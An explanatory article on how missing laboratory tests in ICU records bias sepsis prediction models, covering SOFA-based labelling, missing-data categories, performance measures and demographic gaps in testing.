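# Missing laboratory values and bias in sepsis prediction models trained on ICU records

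## Sepsis models and the gaps in ICU laboratory data

Sepsis prediction models use a patient's hospital record to estimate how likely the patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that follows an infection. Researchers train many of these models on records from intensive care units (ICUs), where staff monitor patients more closely and record more data than on other wards. Even there, most laboratory values are missing at any given hour, because the record contains a blood test result only if a clinician ordered the test. Clinicians order more tests for patients who seem sicker. They may also order more in one hospital than in another, or for one group of patients than for another with the same illness. A model trained on these records can therefore make poor predictions for patients who are tested less, even if its published scores look good.

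Nearly 1.7 million people in the United States develop sepsis each year and 270,000 die of it, according to Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*. Research they cite links each hour of delay in treating septic shock, the most severe form, to a 3.6 to 9.9% rise in mortality, which is why so many groups have tried to predict sepsis before it is obvious.

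### Sepsis-3 and the SOFA score

Sepsis is a syndrome that doctors recognise from a combination of findings, because no single test can confirm it. The current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, comes from a task force of 19 specialists. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines the condition as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Nobody can measure a dysregulated response directly, so the task force added a working rule that can be applied to hospital data. Under this rule, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection and the patient's SOFA score rises by at least 2 points.

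The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score grades each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4. The grades for the lungs, blood clotting, liver and kidneys depend on laboratory values: the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, the platelet count, bilirubin and creatinine, respectively. Low urine output can also raise the kidney grade. The circulation grade depends on blood pressure and the dose of drugs that support it, and the brain grade depends on a bedside scale of consciousness. About one in ten hospital patients with suspected infection and a SOFA score of 2 or more die.

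A patient with pneumonia whose creatinine rises from a normal level to 2.5 mg/dL gains 2 SOFA points, enough to meet the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. If nobody had ordered the test and the other organ scores had stayed at 0, the record would show no sepsis. The infection criterion also depends on what clinicians did, since researchers usually infer suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) updated the score in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, but the public datasets that modellers rely on are older than the update.

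### What a prediction model does

A SOFA score measures damage a patient already has, whereas a prediction model should give warning before the damage appears. One widely used version of the prediction task comes from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, an open competition with entries from 104 teams. The organisers supplied each ICU stay as a table with one row per hour and 40 columns. Eight columns hold vital signs such as heart rate and temperature, 26 hold laboratory values, and six hold demographic and administrative facts such as age, sex and the time since admission to the ICU.

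Every hour, a team's program had to produce a risk score and a yes-or-no prediction using only data available by then. On the organisers' data page, *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019) explain that they shifted the sepsis labels six hours earlier. A program that learns to reproduce the labels therefore learns to warn six hours before onset.

During training, the algorithm repeatedly computes a risk for each patient-hour in the old records, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. Many algorithms cannot do this when values are missing, so the modeller has to fill them in first. Others can train on incomplete data. For example, XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, learns at each fork which branch a patient should take when the value is missing.

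The staff ultimately receive a list of patients. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) uses XGBoost models trained on the Challenge data and gives the example of a 100-bed unit that raises alerts on the ten patients with the highest predicted risk. A patient ranked eleventh is left off the list, even if a lactate test that was never done might have settled whether they belonged on it.

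### How sparse the records are

Much of this research uses four public datasets. MIMIC-III covers critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). MIMIC-IV covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 73,181 ICU stays in version 2.2, and *M3*, a 2026 paper on software for querying the database, reports 94,458 in the current version 3.1. The eICU database is much broader, with 200,859 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, according to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018). The public part of the Challenge data covers 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, Emory University Hospital and, again, Beth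 Israel Deaconess.

So a single Boston hospital supplies all or part of three of the four datasets, and its habits of ordering tests have had an outsized influence on the field. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, reviewed 34 studies of sepsis models and found that nine used MIMIC-III, four used MIMIC-IV and three used the Challenge data. The two MIMIC datasets also overlap from 2008 to 2012, and because the curators gave every patient a new identifier, nobody can match patients across the two. A researcher who trains on MIMIC-III and tests on MIMIC-IV may be testing on some of the same people. (The curators offer a subset of MIMIC-III without the shared patients for this reason.)

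The Challenge data have the best-documented sparsity. Siddappa and colleagues found that 71.9% of values were missing across 39 of the 40 variables in 1,552,210 patient-hours. Laboratory values were missing more often, with 25 of the 26 laboratory variables blank in more than 90% of patient-hours and glucose blank in 83%.

Those percentages make testing look less frequent than it was. Reyna and colleagues found that staff updated most vital signs hourly but most laboratory values about once a day. A test drawn every morning fills one of 24 hourly rows and leaves its column 96% blank, even though no test was missed. The time between laboratory measurements is more informative. The median was 5 hours and the longest was 326 hours, nearly two weeks. Even the median makes the gaps look somewhat shorter than they were, because a patient who is tested constantly contributes many short waits and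 a patient who never has a second test contributes none.

Counting by day instead of by hour removes the effect of the hourly grid. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, checked whether adult patients in MIMIC-III had a result for each of 36 common laboratory tests on each of their first three days in the ICU. Depending on the test and the day, between 1.4% and 88% of patients had none. Lactate and total bilirubin were both missing for more than 60% of patients. Bilirubin is the only input to SOFA's liver grade, so for most of these patients the day's results could not support any liver grade. These records are older, and ordering habits may have changed since 2012, but they show that a large part of the missing data is not a product of the hourly grid.

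Laboratory data collection also differs between hospitals. In eICU, 96% of hospitals have laboratory data for at least 80% of their stays, but a stay counts if it has a single result of any kind. The Challenge organisers kept data from a third hospital system hidden and used them only for scoring. The programs generally did much worse on these data than on data from the two hospitals that had supplied training data. The organisers observed that programs tuned too closely to the shared data typically underperformed on the hidden set, particularly if they had learned one hospital's way of collecting data.

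### Why a value is absent

The most common reason for a missing value is presumably that no clinician saw a need for the test. A clinician whose patient is recovering well after routine surgery has no reason to order a lactate test. Values are also missing between scheduled tests. When creatinine is measured each morning, the 22 or 23 hours between measurements stay empty. The test may also be unavailable. Singer and colleagues acknowledged that lactate measurement is not universally available, especially in developing countries, and some members of their task force worried that requiring it for septic shock would make the diagnosis impossible where the test is lacking.

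Some results are missing from the dataset even though a laboratory performed the test. The eICU microbiology table, which should list cultures and the bacteria they grew, is empty for 89% of the hospitals. Care providers entered these results by hand, and the local laboratory systems did not send them automatically. A modeller who assumed that a missing result meant no test would wrongly conclude that these hospitals never tested for bacteria.

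All of these cases appear in the Challenge data as "NaN" (not a number), which means only that the hour has no recorded measurement. But the reasons for the missing values imply very different things about the patient. Researchers call missingness informative when the absence of a value itself carries information about the patient or the care given.

There is good evidence that in ICUs, which laboratory tests are missing is related to how ill the patient is. Sharafoddini and colleagues found that patients with higher scores on SAPS-II, a measure of illness severity, had fewer missing tests, with a rank correlation of −0.315 on the first day. Part of this correlation may come from the score itself, since SAPS-II uses several laboratory values and unmeasured ones are usually scored as normal. But missingness was also negatively correlated (−0.233) with an index that counts a patient's other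 diseases and does not depend on the day's blood tests. A model they trained only on which tests were present or absent, without the results, predicted death within 30 days of discharge moderately well. The study was done at one hospital and predicted mortality, not sepsis, so the size of the effect may differ for sepsis or at other hospitals.

### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

Statisticians sort missing data into three categories, based on what the chance that a value is missing depends on. The scheme goes back to Donald Rubin in 1976.

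Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of a gap is the same for every patient, whatever their condition. For example, if an analyser breaks down one night and that night's lactate samples are lost, the patients without a lactate result do not differ systematically from those with one.

Values are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded data. The name misleads many people, because the gaps may follow a strict rule. Suppose clinicians on a unit order a lactate test whenever the charted blood pressure falls below a set level, and at no other time. Among patients with the same charted pressure, testing then does not depend on the lactate level.

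Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that they are missing depends on information the dataset lacks, which may be the missing values themselves. For example, a doctor may order a lactate test because a nurse pressed a patient's fingertip and saw the colour return slowly, a sign of poor circulation that often goes with high lactate. The Challenge's 40 variables do not include capillary refill, so if two patients have identical recorded vital signs and only one had the test, that patient is likely to have the higher lactate.

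Let R indicate whether the value is present. Under MCAR, P(R | everything) = P(R). Under MAR, P(R | everything) = P(R | observed data). Under MNAR, the MAR equation does not hold. The category therefore depends on what the dataset contains as well as on the test. If the nurse had charted the slow capillary refill and the curators had kept it, the same order for the same patient would count as MAR.

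The data can sometimes rule out MCAR. If testing rises as charted blood pressure falls, the gaps do not occur completely at random. But the data alone cannot separate MAR from MNAR. Suppose 100 patients have the same charted vital signs, and 40 of them have a lactate measurement, averaging 3 mmol/L. If the gaps are MAR, the other 60 would also average about 3. If doctors chose the 40 because of how their fingertips looked, which was not charted, the gaps are MNAR and the other 60 might average 1.5. The dataset would be identical in both cases, because they differ only in the 60 values that nobody measured.

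Siddappa and colleagues think ICU laboratory values are probably missing not at random (MNAR), because clinicians order tests when they suspect a patient is getting worse. They also point out that a link between testing and severity cannot by itself distinguish MNAR from missing at random (MAR). That requires information from outside the records, such as lactate results from a period when a hospital tested every patient. Where such information is unavailable, Sharafoddini and colleagues advise modellers to check their assumptions with clinicians.

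The standard remedies for missing values each assume a particular category of missingness. Keeping only the patients with complete records gives sound results if the gaps are MCAR, which is rarely plausible in a hospital. Imputation, which replaces a missing value with an estimate, commonly assumes that patients with similar charts have similar values whether or not anyone tested them. In the example of the 100 patients, that assumption would put a lactate of 3 into 60 records where the true value might be half that.

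### How to measure a model's performance

Five measures come up constantly, and one of the models that Siddappa and colleagues trained on the Challenge data can illustrate them. This model replaces each missing value with the average among the training patients. They tested it on 12,101 ICU patients held out of training, 880 of whom developed sepsis.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. This model scored 0.804, so it ranked about four in five such pairs correctly. Lee and colleagues combined results from published sepsis models and got a pooled AUROC of 0.913. They also estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983, or from mediocre to excellent.

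The alert rate is the share of patients whom the model flags, and sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags. At an alert rate of 10%, the model flagged 1,211 patients and had a sensitivity of 40%. It caught about 352 of the 880 septic patients and missed 528, while about 859 alerts were false. Doubling the alert rate to 20% raised sensitivity to about 60% but also doubled the number of patients flagged, so sensitivity is hard to interpret without the alert rate. Siddappa and colleagues cite an external test of a widely used commercial model across hospital inpatients in general, in which the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of sepsis cases before onset.

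Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how patients are ranked, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. In the Challenge test set, 7.3% of patients developed sepsis, but the ten models tested by Siddappa and colleagues predicted average risks of only 3.3% to 4.5%. Reading those predictions as true probabilities would underestimate the risk by about half.

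AUROC is also a poor guide to which patients a model flags. In the same study, models with almost equal AUROC could flag noticeably different patients when only the method of filling in missing values changed.

A performance gap is the difference in a stated measure between two patient groups. The model in the example had an AUROC of 0.788 for patients at Beth Israel Deaconess and 0.814 for those at Emory, a gap of 0.026. The size of the gap depends on the measure. If a model scores every patient in one group slightly too low, it may still rank the patients within that group correctly, so the two groups can have the same AUROC. With one alert threshold for everyone, though, the model will miss more of the sepsis in the group with the lowered scores.

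### How missing tests lead to bias

Uneven testing could produce that sort of error. If clinicians test one of two equally ill groups less, the missing results can bias the model's inputs, labels and evaluation. The model receives fewer abnormal results from the less-tested group, so it may rate those patients as healthier than they are. A patient whose creatinine nobody measured may never get the 2 SOFA points that would mark the case as sepsis, and the model then trains on that case as an example of a patient without sepsis. The evaluation data contain the same faulty labels, so a septic patient missed by both the label and the model counts as a correct prediction.

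## Measuring which patients get tested

Model builders and auditors can check for uneven testing before training a sepsis model by comparing three measures across patient groups for each laboratory test: the share of patients who ever had the test, the time until the first one, and the number of tests per day. They need all three because groups can match on one measure and differ on another. For example, every patient in two groups may eventually have a lactate test, but one group may wait an hour for it and the other ten. A model that has to warn staff six hours before sepsis begins would then have much less lactate data for the group that waited longer.

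### Three ways to count tests

The simplest measure is the share of patients who ever had the test, but it rises with length of stay. A patient who spends two weeks in an ICU has more chances to be tested than one who leaves after a day, so researchers often count only tests done within a fixed window, such as the first 24 hours.

The time to the first test is easy to get wrong because some patients never have one. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients in one group have a lactate test, but only 50 of 100 in another do. If the tested patients in both groups waited a median of three hours, an analyst who looks only at them will find no difference. Survival analysis avoids this mistake by counting untested patients as still waiting until they leave the ICU. It usually produces a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the patients still waiting in each group get their first test.

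An analyst counting tests per day has to decide how to count tests ordered together. One complete blood count fills several columns of the record, including haemoglobin, platelets and white cells, so counting columns would count a single order several times. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, studied 35 laboratory tests in MIMIC-III and averaged the counts of tests that clinicians order together. They calculated rates of missing values only for vital signs, where an hour without a reading counts as missing. Blood tests have no hourly schedule, so an analyst can count only the tests performed.

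*Differences in Arterial Blood Gas Testing by Race and Sex* (Matos, Alwakeel and colleagues, 2025) measured whether, how soon and how often patients were tested in 184,178 ICU admissions at 161 US hospitals between 2001 and 2019. An arterial blood gas test supplies the oxygen pressure for SOFA's lung grade, but only 35% of admissions had a result. After adjustment for SOFA score, age, hospital and other factors, Black patients had lower odds of being tested (tested patients divided by untested) than White patients, with an odds ratio of 0.859. If 35% of White patients had the test, this ratio would put the share of Black patients at about 32%. Among patients not yet tested, Black patients got their first test at a rate 17% lower than White patients did (hazard ratio 0.833). Black patients also had about 9% fewer repeat tests.

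Asian patients had gaps of a similar size on all three measures. Women also had fewer, later and less frequent tests than men, though the differences were smaller, at 4 to 7%.

The Challenge data have no column for race, ethnicity or language, so researchers using them can compare testing only by features such as sex, age and hospital. In Shi and colleagues' sample of 23,426 MIMIC-III patients, race or ethnicity was missing for 14.7% and language for 40.5%. Leaving out patients of unknown race can distort the comparison, since 2.6% of them died within their first five days in the ICU, compared with 1.9% of the others.

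A full audit also requires 312 comparisons (26 laboratory tests × three measures × four pairs of groups). About 16 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance alone. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

### Comparing similar patients

A raw gap in testing between two groups may only mean that the less-tested group is less ill. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. It covers seven common tests in emergency department visits by Black and White adults at two teaching hospitals, with 336,824 visits at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston from 2011 to 2019 and 541,310 at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor from 2015 to 2022.

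In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. White patients also had higher rates of every other test except D-dimer, which helps rule out blood clots. But the White patients were older, with a median age of 55 compared with 46, and triage nurses had rated their cases as slightly more urgent.

The researchers then paired visits by Black patients with visits by White patients of the same age, sex, chief complaint (the reason for coming) and triage score. They excluded visits without an exact match. The gap in blood count testing in Boston fell from 9.1 points to 1.7. The remaining gaps were very similar at the two hospitals.

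| Test | Boston: White rate minus Black rate, in points (95% interval) | Michigan: White rate minus Black rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel, which includes creatinine | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

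For the other three tests, no difference was significant at both hospitals.

The blood culture gap is the smallest in the table, but it may matter most for sepsis because culture orders count towards the infection criterion of Sepsis-3. Only about one patient in ten had a culture, so the 0.9-point gap means that Black patients were roughly 8% less likely to have one than matched White patients. The gap in blood counts is 1.7 points, but the relative difference is less than 3%.

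In Boston, exact matching kept only 51% of the visits by Black patients and 19% of those by White patients. Staff type the chief complaint as free text, so a patient with an unusual complaint, or an ordinary one described in unusual words, is unlikely to be matched. The matched results therefore describe people with common complaints. Matching on more variables would have shrunk the sample further, and Chang and colleagues point out that some candidate variables, such as a patient's past use of healthcare, may themselves be biased.

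They also ran the comparison separately for admitted and discharged patients. Some gaps narrowed, but the researchers warn against interpreting this as less bias, because clinicians admitted 37.7% of the matched White patients in Boston and 35.0% of the matched Black patients. If the same judgement about how ill a patient is affects both admission and testing, comparing only admitted patients hides part of its effect. Every ICU dataset has this problem because it contains only admitted patients.

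ICU cohorts are often too small for exact matching, so researchers usually use a statistical model to adjust for differences between patients. Shi and colleagues used targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which combines a model of how often patients have a test with a model of which group they belong to. The estimate is sound if either model is correct and the dataset records every relevant difference between the groups, but datasets rarely record them all.

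Another approach is to divide the number of tests a unit's patients had by the number expected for similar patients. Yawata, Uchino and colleagues (2026), in *Association between ICU-level variation in arterial blood gas utilization and in-hospital mortality*, did this for 117,546 patients in 87 Japanese ICUs. They predicted each patient's number of blood gas tests in the first 24 hours from the patient's characteristics. A ratio of 1 means that a unit tests as much as expected for its patients. The ratio averaged 0.83 in the third of units that tested least and 1.11 in the third that tested most. Before adjustment, unit averages ranged from about two tests per patient to nearly six. The registry records at most six tests per patient, so the true range is probably wider.

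Differences in testing rates between hospitals or units can create a gap between patient groups even if no clinician treats the groups differently. Suppose one hospital gives a lactate test to 90% of its patients and another to 50%, whatever their group. If 80% of group A go to the first hospital and 80% of group B to the second, then 82% of group A and 58% of group B get the test. Adjusting for hospital would remove this 24-point gap, which is right if the aim is to learn whether clinicians treat similar patients differently. But a model trained on the pooled records is exposed to the whole gap, so its builder should calculate the gap both with and without the adjustment.

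### Lactate testing in ICU patients with sepsis

The Michigan and Boston visits were emergency visits for any reason. The most direct evidence on ICU patients with sepsis comes from *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025). The study included 15,601 adults in MIMIC-IV who met the Sepsis-3 definition and stayed in the ICU for at least a day, and it adjusted for 12 factors, including SOFA score, other diseases and the source of the infection.

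Black patients were slightly more likely than White patients to have a lactate test on the first day, with an odds ratio of 1.19 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.34). If 80% of White patients had the test, this ratio would mean that about 83% of Black patients did. The odds ratios for Asian patients (1.08), Hispanic patients (0.98), women (1.02) and patients with limited English (0.96) were all compatible with no difference.

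The results for testing over the whole stay were different. Women had 6% fewer lactate tests per day than men (rate ratio 0.94, interval 0.90 to 0.98), while the differences between racial groups were not significant. Patients proficient in English had 6% more tests per day than those with limited English, but the interval ran from 3% fewer to 16% more. Planned admission had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 70%, presumably because many of these patients had just had major surgery and staff monitored them on a routine schedule.

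The paper's flow chart removes 4,034 stays without lactate data to reach 15,601 patients, and its table of patient characteristics lists a first-day lactate for all of them. The odds of having a test cannot be estimated from patients who all had it, so the first-day result presumably comes from the 19,635 stays in the data before that removal, about a fifth of which had no lactate result.

The study included only patients who met Sepsis-3, so it excluded septic patients who had too few tests to meet the definition. It can therefore show how closely staff monitored patients whose records indicate sepsis, but not whether sepsis went unrecorded more often in one group than another.

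### What could explain the remaining gap

*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes three mechanisms that can leave one group with more missing values than another. Each leads to a different category of missingness, and so to different assumptions about the unmeasured values.

One mechanism is limited access to care. Members of a group may live farther from a hospital, have worse insurance or depend on hospitals with less equipment, so they get fewer tests however ill they are. In the simplest version, the chance of having a result depends only on the group: P(R | everything) = P(R | group). The gaps are then MCAR within each group and MAR overall, as long as the dataset records the group. If uninsured patients are the relevant group and the dataset has no insurance column, the gaps may be MNAR.

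Access also differs by test. *Epidemiology, Management, and Outcomes of Patients Hospitalized With Community-Acquired Infection* (2026) followed 940 patients at hospitals with limited resources in Southeast Asia. Staff sent blood cultures for 96% of them on admission but measured lactate in only 32%. Limited access is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Clinicians were evidently choosing whom to test, since 43% of the patients with sepsis had a lactate test, compared with 12% of those without sepsis.

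A second mechanism is a guideline that fits one group better than another. Jeanselme and colleagues give the example of heart failure, for which men more often report chest pain and women more often report fatigue. If a guideline recommends a heart scan for chest pain, women with heart failure will have fewer scans even when doctors apply the same rule to everyone. The missing scan results are MAR if the dataset records the symptoms that trigger the test.

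SEP-1, a US quality standard for treating sepsis, requires staff to repeat a lactate test within six hours if the first result is high, so whether a second value exists depends partly on the first recorded value. Staff do not always comply. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025) examined 590 patients at four hospitals, 255 of whom did not receive care that met the standard. A missing repeat lactate was one reason in 50 of those cases.

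A testing rule can also go wrong because of errors in the device that triggers it. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and clinicians may order a blood gas test when its reading falls too low. *Disparities in hypoxemia detection by pulse oximetry* compared oximeter readings with blood gas results from 26,603 patients. The estimated probability of having low oxygen that the oximeter missed was 6.2% for Black patients, 6.6% for Asian patients and 3.6% for White patients. If clinicians order a blood gas whenever the reading drops below the same number, Black and Asian patients will get fewer tests than White patients with the same true oxygen level. That could account for some of the gap that Matos and colleagues found. Because the reading is in the chart, the missing blood gas values would be MAR, so missingness can be MAR and still be unfair to a group.

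In the third mechanism, which Jeanselme and colleagues call confirmation bias, clinicians order a test only when they expect an abnormal result. If that expectation comes from uncharted signs, such as slow capillary refill, the missing values are MNAR.

Clinicians' expectations can raise testing as well as lower it. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (2026), a paper on the context missing from healthcare data, reports that among almost 25,000 MIMIC-IV patients, Black patients had 6% more blood sugar tests than White patients and Hispanic patients had 11% more, after adjustment for severity and other diseases. The paper suggests that clinicians may have perceived Black and Hispanic patients as at greater risk of low blood sugar, whether or not they were. An analyst who took frequent testing as a sign of severe illness would overestimate how ill these patients were.

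Several mechanisms can affect who gets a given test, and their mix differs between tests, which is probably why the direction of the gaps varies so much. Black patients had fewer blood cultures and blood gases than similar White patients but more troponin, blood sugar and first-day lactate tests. Where a protocol prompts the test, as SEP-1 does for lactate, clinicians' expectations may matter less. Even when group membership plays no part in any decision, a group can have fewer results if the disease is rarer in that group or produces different symptoms, as Jeanselme and colleagues note.

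How easily staff can draw blood may also affect who gets tested. Shi and colleagues included only patients with an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that lets nurses take samples at any time, and found no consistent differences in laboratory testing by race. The clearest exception was haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, which staff measured 2.75 times in the first 24 hours for White patients and 2.49 times for Black patients. However, Matos and colleagues found gaps in blood gas testing even among patients with arterial lines.

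Testing in MIMIC-III varied more clearly with age than with race. The number of laboratory tests fell steadily with age, even after adjustment for severity, but older patients had most vital signs checked more often. An audit therefore needs a separate result for each test. If the gaps in the matched emergency visits were averaged, for example, the extra troponin tests for Black patients would offset their missing blood cultures.

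### When severity scores mislead

All of these adjustments assume that the severity score is equally accurate in every group. Researchers often give an organ system a SOFA score of 0 if nobody tested it, so undertested patients look healthier than they are. In a hypothetical example, 80% of group A's patients with a true SOFA score of 6 have a lactate test, as do 60% of those with a true score of 4. Group B's patients all have a true score of 6, and 60% of them have a lactate test. Their recorded score is only 4 because nobody measured their bilirubin, which would have added 2 points. An analyst who compares them with group A's patients at 4 finds that 60% of both had the test and reports no gap, although the true gap is 20 percentage points.

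When no blood gas exists, researchers often estimate SOFA's lung grade from an oximeter reading, but this does not solve the problem. A reading that is too high makes the lungs look healthier than they are, and by the probabilities above, that happens more often for Black and Asian patients.

Scores can also be missing for whole hospitals. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (2021) compared blood gas testing in about 3.6 million hospital encounters. White patients had a test in 5.6% of encounters, Asian patients in 3.4%, Black patients in 2.8% and Hispanic patients in 1.9%, although their SOFA grades for the lungs and circulation were similar. But two of the health systems, Emory and Grady, supplied no SOFA data, so 46,381 of the about 88,000 encounters in the paper's main sample (52.7%) had no score. The similar grades apparently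 describe a small fraction of the patients whose testing rates the paper compares, so they are weak evidence that the groups were equally ill.

Triage scores depend on a nurse's judgement, and a nurse may rate the same problem differently in Black and White patients. For this reason, Chang and colleagues repeated their matching without the triage score, and they got similar results. An auditor of ICU data can adjust first for the full SOFA score, then only for the parts that need no blood test, such as blood pressure and consciousness, and check whether the gap changes. These parts may have their own biases, but a missing test does not set them to 0.

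### From a testing gap to undertesting

Undertesting means that patients in one group are less likely to be tested than patients at the same risk in another group. A testing gap that remains after adjustment may reflect undertesting, unrecorded differences in illness, or overtesting of the other group. Chang and colleagues say that the gaps they found could reflect either undertesting or overtesting.

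Outcomes offer limited help in deciding whether untested patients needed the test. In the Japanese ICUs, patients in the units that tested most had 13% lower odds of dying in hospital than patients in the units that tested least, but the interval ran from 25% lower to 2% higher. This result neither establishes nor rules out that the extra tests saved lives. It also compares units, and differences between units may have little to do with whether the patients a particular clinician leaves untested needed the test.

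Test results can also suggest whether clinicians wait until patients in one group are more ill before testing them, since the tested patients in that group should then have more abnormal results. In the MIMIC-IV lactate study, the median first-day lactate was 2.5 mmol/L for non-White patients and 2.2 for White patients. This is consistent with later testing of non-White patients, but also with a simpler explanation, that they were more ill and clinicians applied the same standard to everyone. For example, if clinicians test every patient whose risk of a high lactate is above 10%, and most tested patients have a risk of 12% in group A and 40% in group B, group B will have far more abnormal results although the threshold is the same.

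Untested patients are more informative. If clinicians test both groups at the same level of risk, untested patients with similar charts should have similar outcomes in either group. An auditor can compare their death rates, because deaths are recorded whether or not anyone ordered a blood test. A higher death rate among one group's untested patients could have other causes, such as worse treatment or an illness unrelated to infection, but it would give clinicians specific charts to review for missed sepsis.

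## Labelling sepsis when tests are missing

A sepsis model learns from labels, but ICU charts do not record hour by hour whether a patient has sepsis. Researchers therefore write a program that applies the Sepsis-3 rule to old records, and they treat its output as the truth during training. When a test is missing, the program can label a septic patient as free of sepsis or date the onset too late.

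### From a record to a label

The program first checks for suspected infection. Under the usual rule, a clinician must have ordered a blood culture and then antibiotics within 72 hours, or antibiotics and then a culture within 24 hours. The earlier of the two events becomes the time of suspicion. Some researchers also set a minimum length of treatment, so that a single precautionary dose does not count. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), which evaluated a sepsis alert in two San Diego emergency departments, required at least four days of intravenous antibiotics.

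The program then looks for organ dysfunction around that time. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied a typical procedure to 74,615 adults with suspected infection in MIMIC-IV, eICU and a Dutch ICU database. They calculated each patient's SOFA score every hour and examined a window from 48 hours before the time of suspicion to 24 hours after it. At each hour, they subtracted the lowest score so far in the window from the current score. They dated the onset of sepsis to the first hour when the difference reached 2 points.

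Suppose a patient's kidneys fail eight hours after ICU admission and creatinine stays at 2.5 mg/dL from then on, which is worth 2 SOFA points. Urine output and all other organ scores stay normal. A clinician orders a blood culture at hour 10 and antibiotics at hour 12, so the window closes at hour 34. The label depends on when somebody measures creatinine.

| Tests ordered | What the program finds | Label |
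|---|---|---|
| Blood culture, creatinine at hour 8 | SOFA rises by 2 points at hour 8 | Sepsis from hour 8 |
| Blood culture, first creatinine at hour 20 | SOFA rises by 2 points at hour 20 | Sepsis from hour 20 |
| Blood culture, first creatinine at hour 36 | No rise before the window closes | No sepsis |
| Blood culture, no creatinine | No rise | No sepsis |
| Creatinine at hour 8, no blood culture | No suspected infection | No sepsis |

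The patient is equally ill in all five rows. Some programs date the onset of sepsis to the time of suspicion if that comes before the SOFA rise. This would move the onset in the second row to hour 10, which is closer to the truth, but the last three rows would stay the same.

Late testing can also create a false case. Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease has had a creatinine of 2.5 for years and arrives with a mild infection. If the program assumes a kidney grade of 0 until the first result, that result looks like a sudden 2-point rise. Zhu and colleagues assumed a starting score of 0 only for patients without known organ dysfunction, which avoids the error if the chart mentions the kidney disease. Patients who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have a recorded diagnosis, so false cases may be more common among them.

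### How to score a missing component

The program also needs a rule for organ systems that nobody tested. *MGP-AttTCN* (2021), a paper on a sepsis model trained on MIMIC-III, compares two options. An earlier study calculated no total SOFA score if any component was missing, whereas *MGP-AttTCN* gives a missing component 0 points. Under the stricter rule, a patient with a creatinine of 2.5 and no bilirubin result cannot meet the definition, because they have no total score, even though the creatinine alone scores the required 2 points. Scoring the missing component as 0 at least lets the program find sepsis through the organs that clinicians did test.

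Most programs combine the zero rule with forward fill, so a component keeps its last measured grade until a new result arrives. Zhu and colleagues did this and set a component to 0 if it had no earlier value. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (2026) describes a version that carries a grade forward for at most 24 hours and then assumes the organ is normal. The time limit prevents very old results from counting as current, but it can produce a false rise. If a patient's bilirubin stays at 4 mg/dL but clinicians measure it only at hours 5 and 40, the liver grade drops from 2 to 0 at hour 29 and returns to 2 at hour 40. If infection is then suspected at hour 60, the program would date the onset of sepsis to hour 40.

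Comparing the program's scores with doctors' scores may not reveal such errors. To validate the automated SOFA calculation, specialists scored 300 randomly chosen patient-days by hand, and the researchers compared the results without filling in missing values. Good agreement in this comparison supports the program's handling of measured values but provides no evidence about its rule for missing ones.

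The updated score, SOFA-2, gives more explicit instructions for handling missing values. According to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* (2026), a commentary on the update, users without an arterial blood gas result may grade the lungs by dividing the pulse oximeter reading by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. They may also assume a normal value when the consciousness score is missing. The oximeter rule should find some patients with failing lungs whom the old score missed because they had no blood gas result, but errors in oximeter readings make it less helpful for Black and Asian patients.

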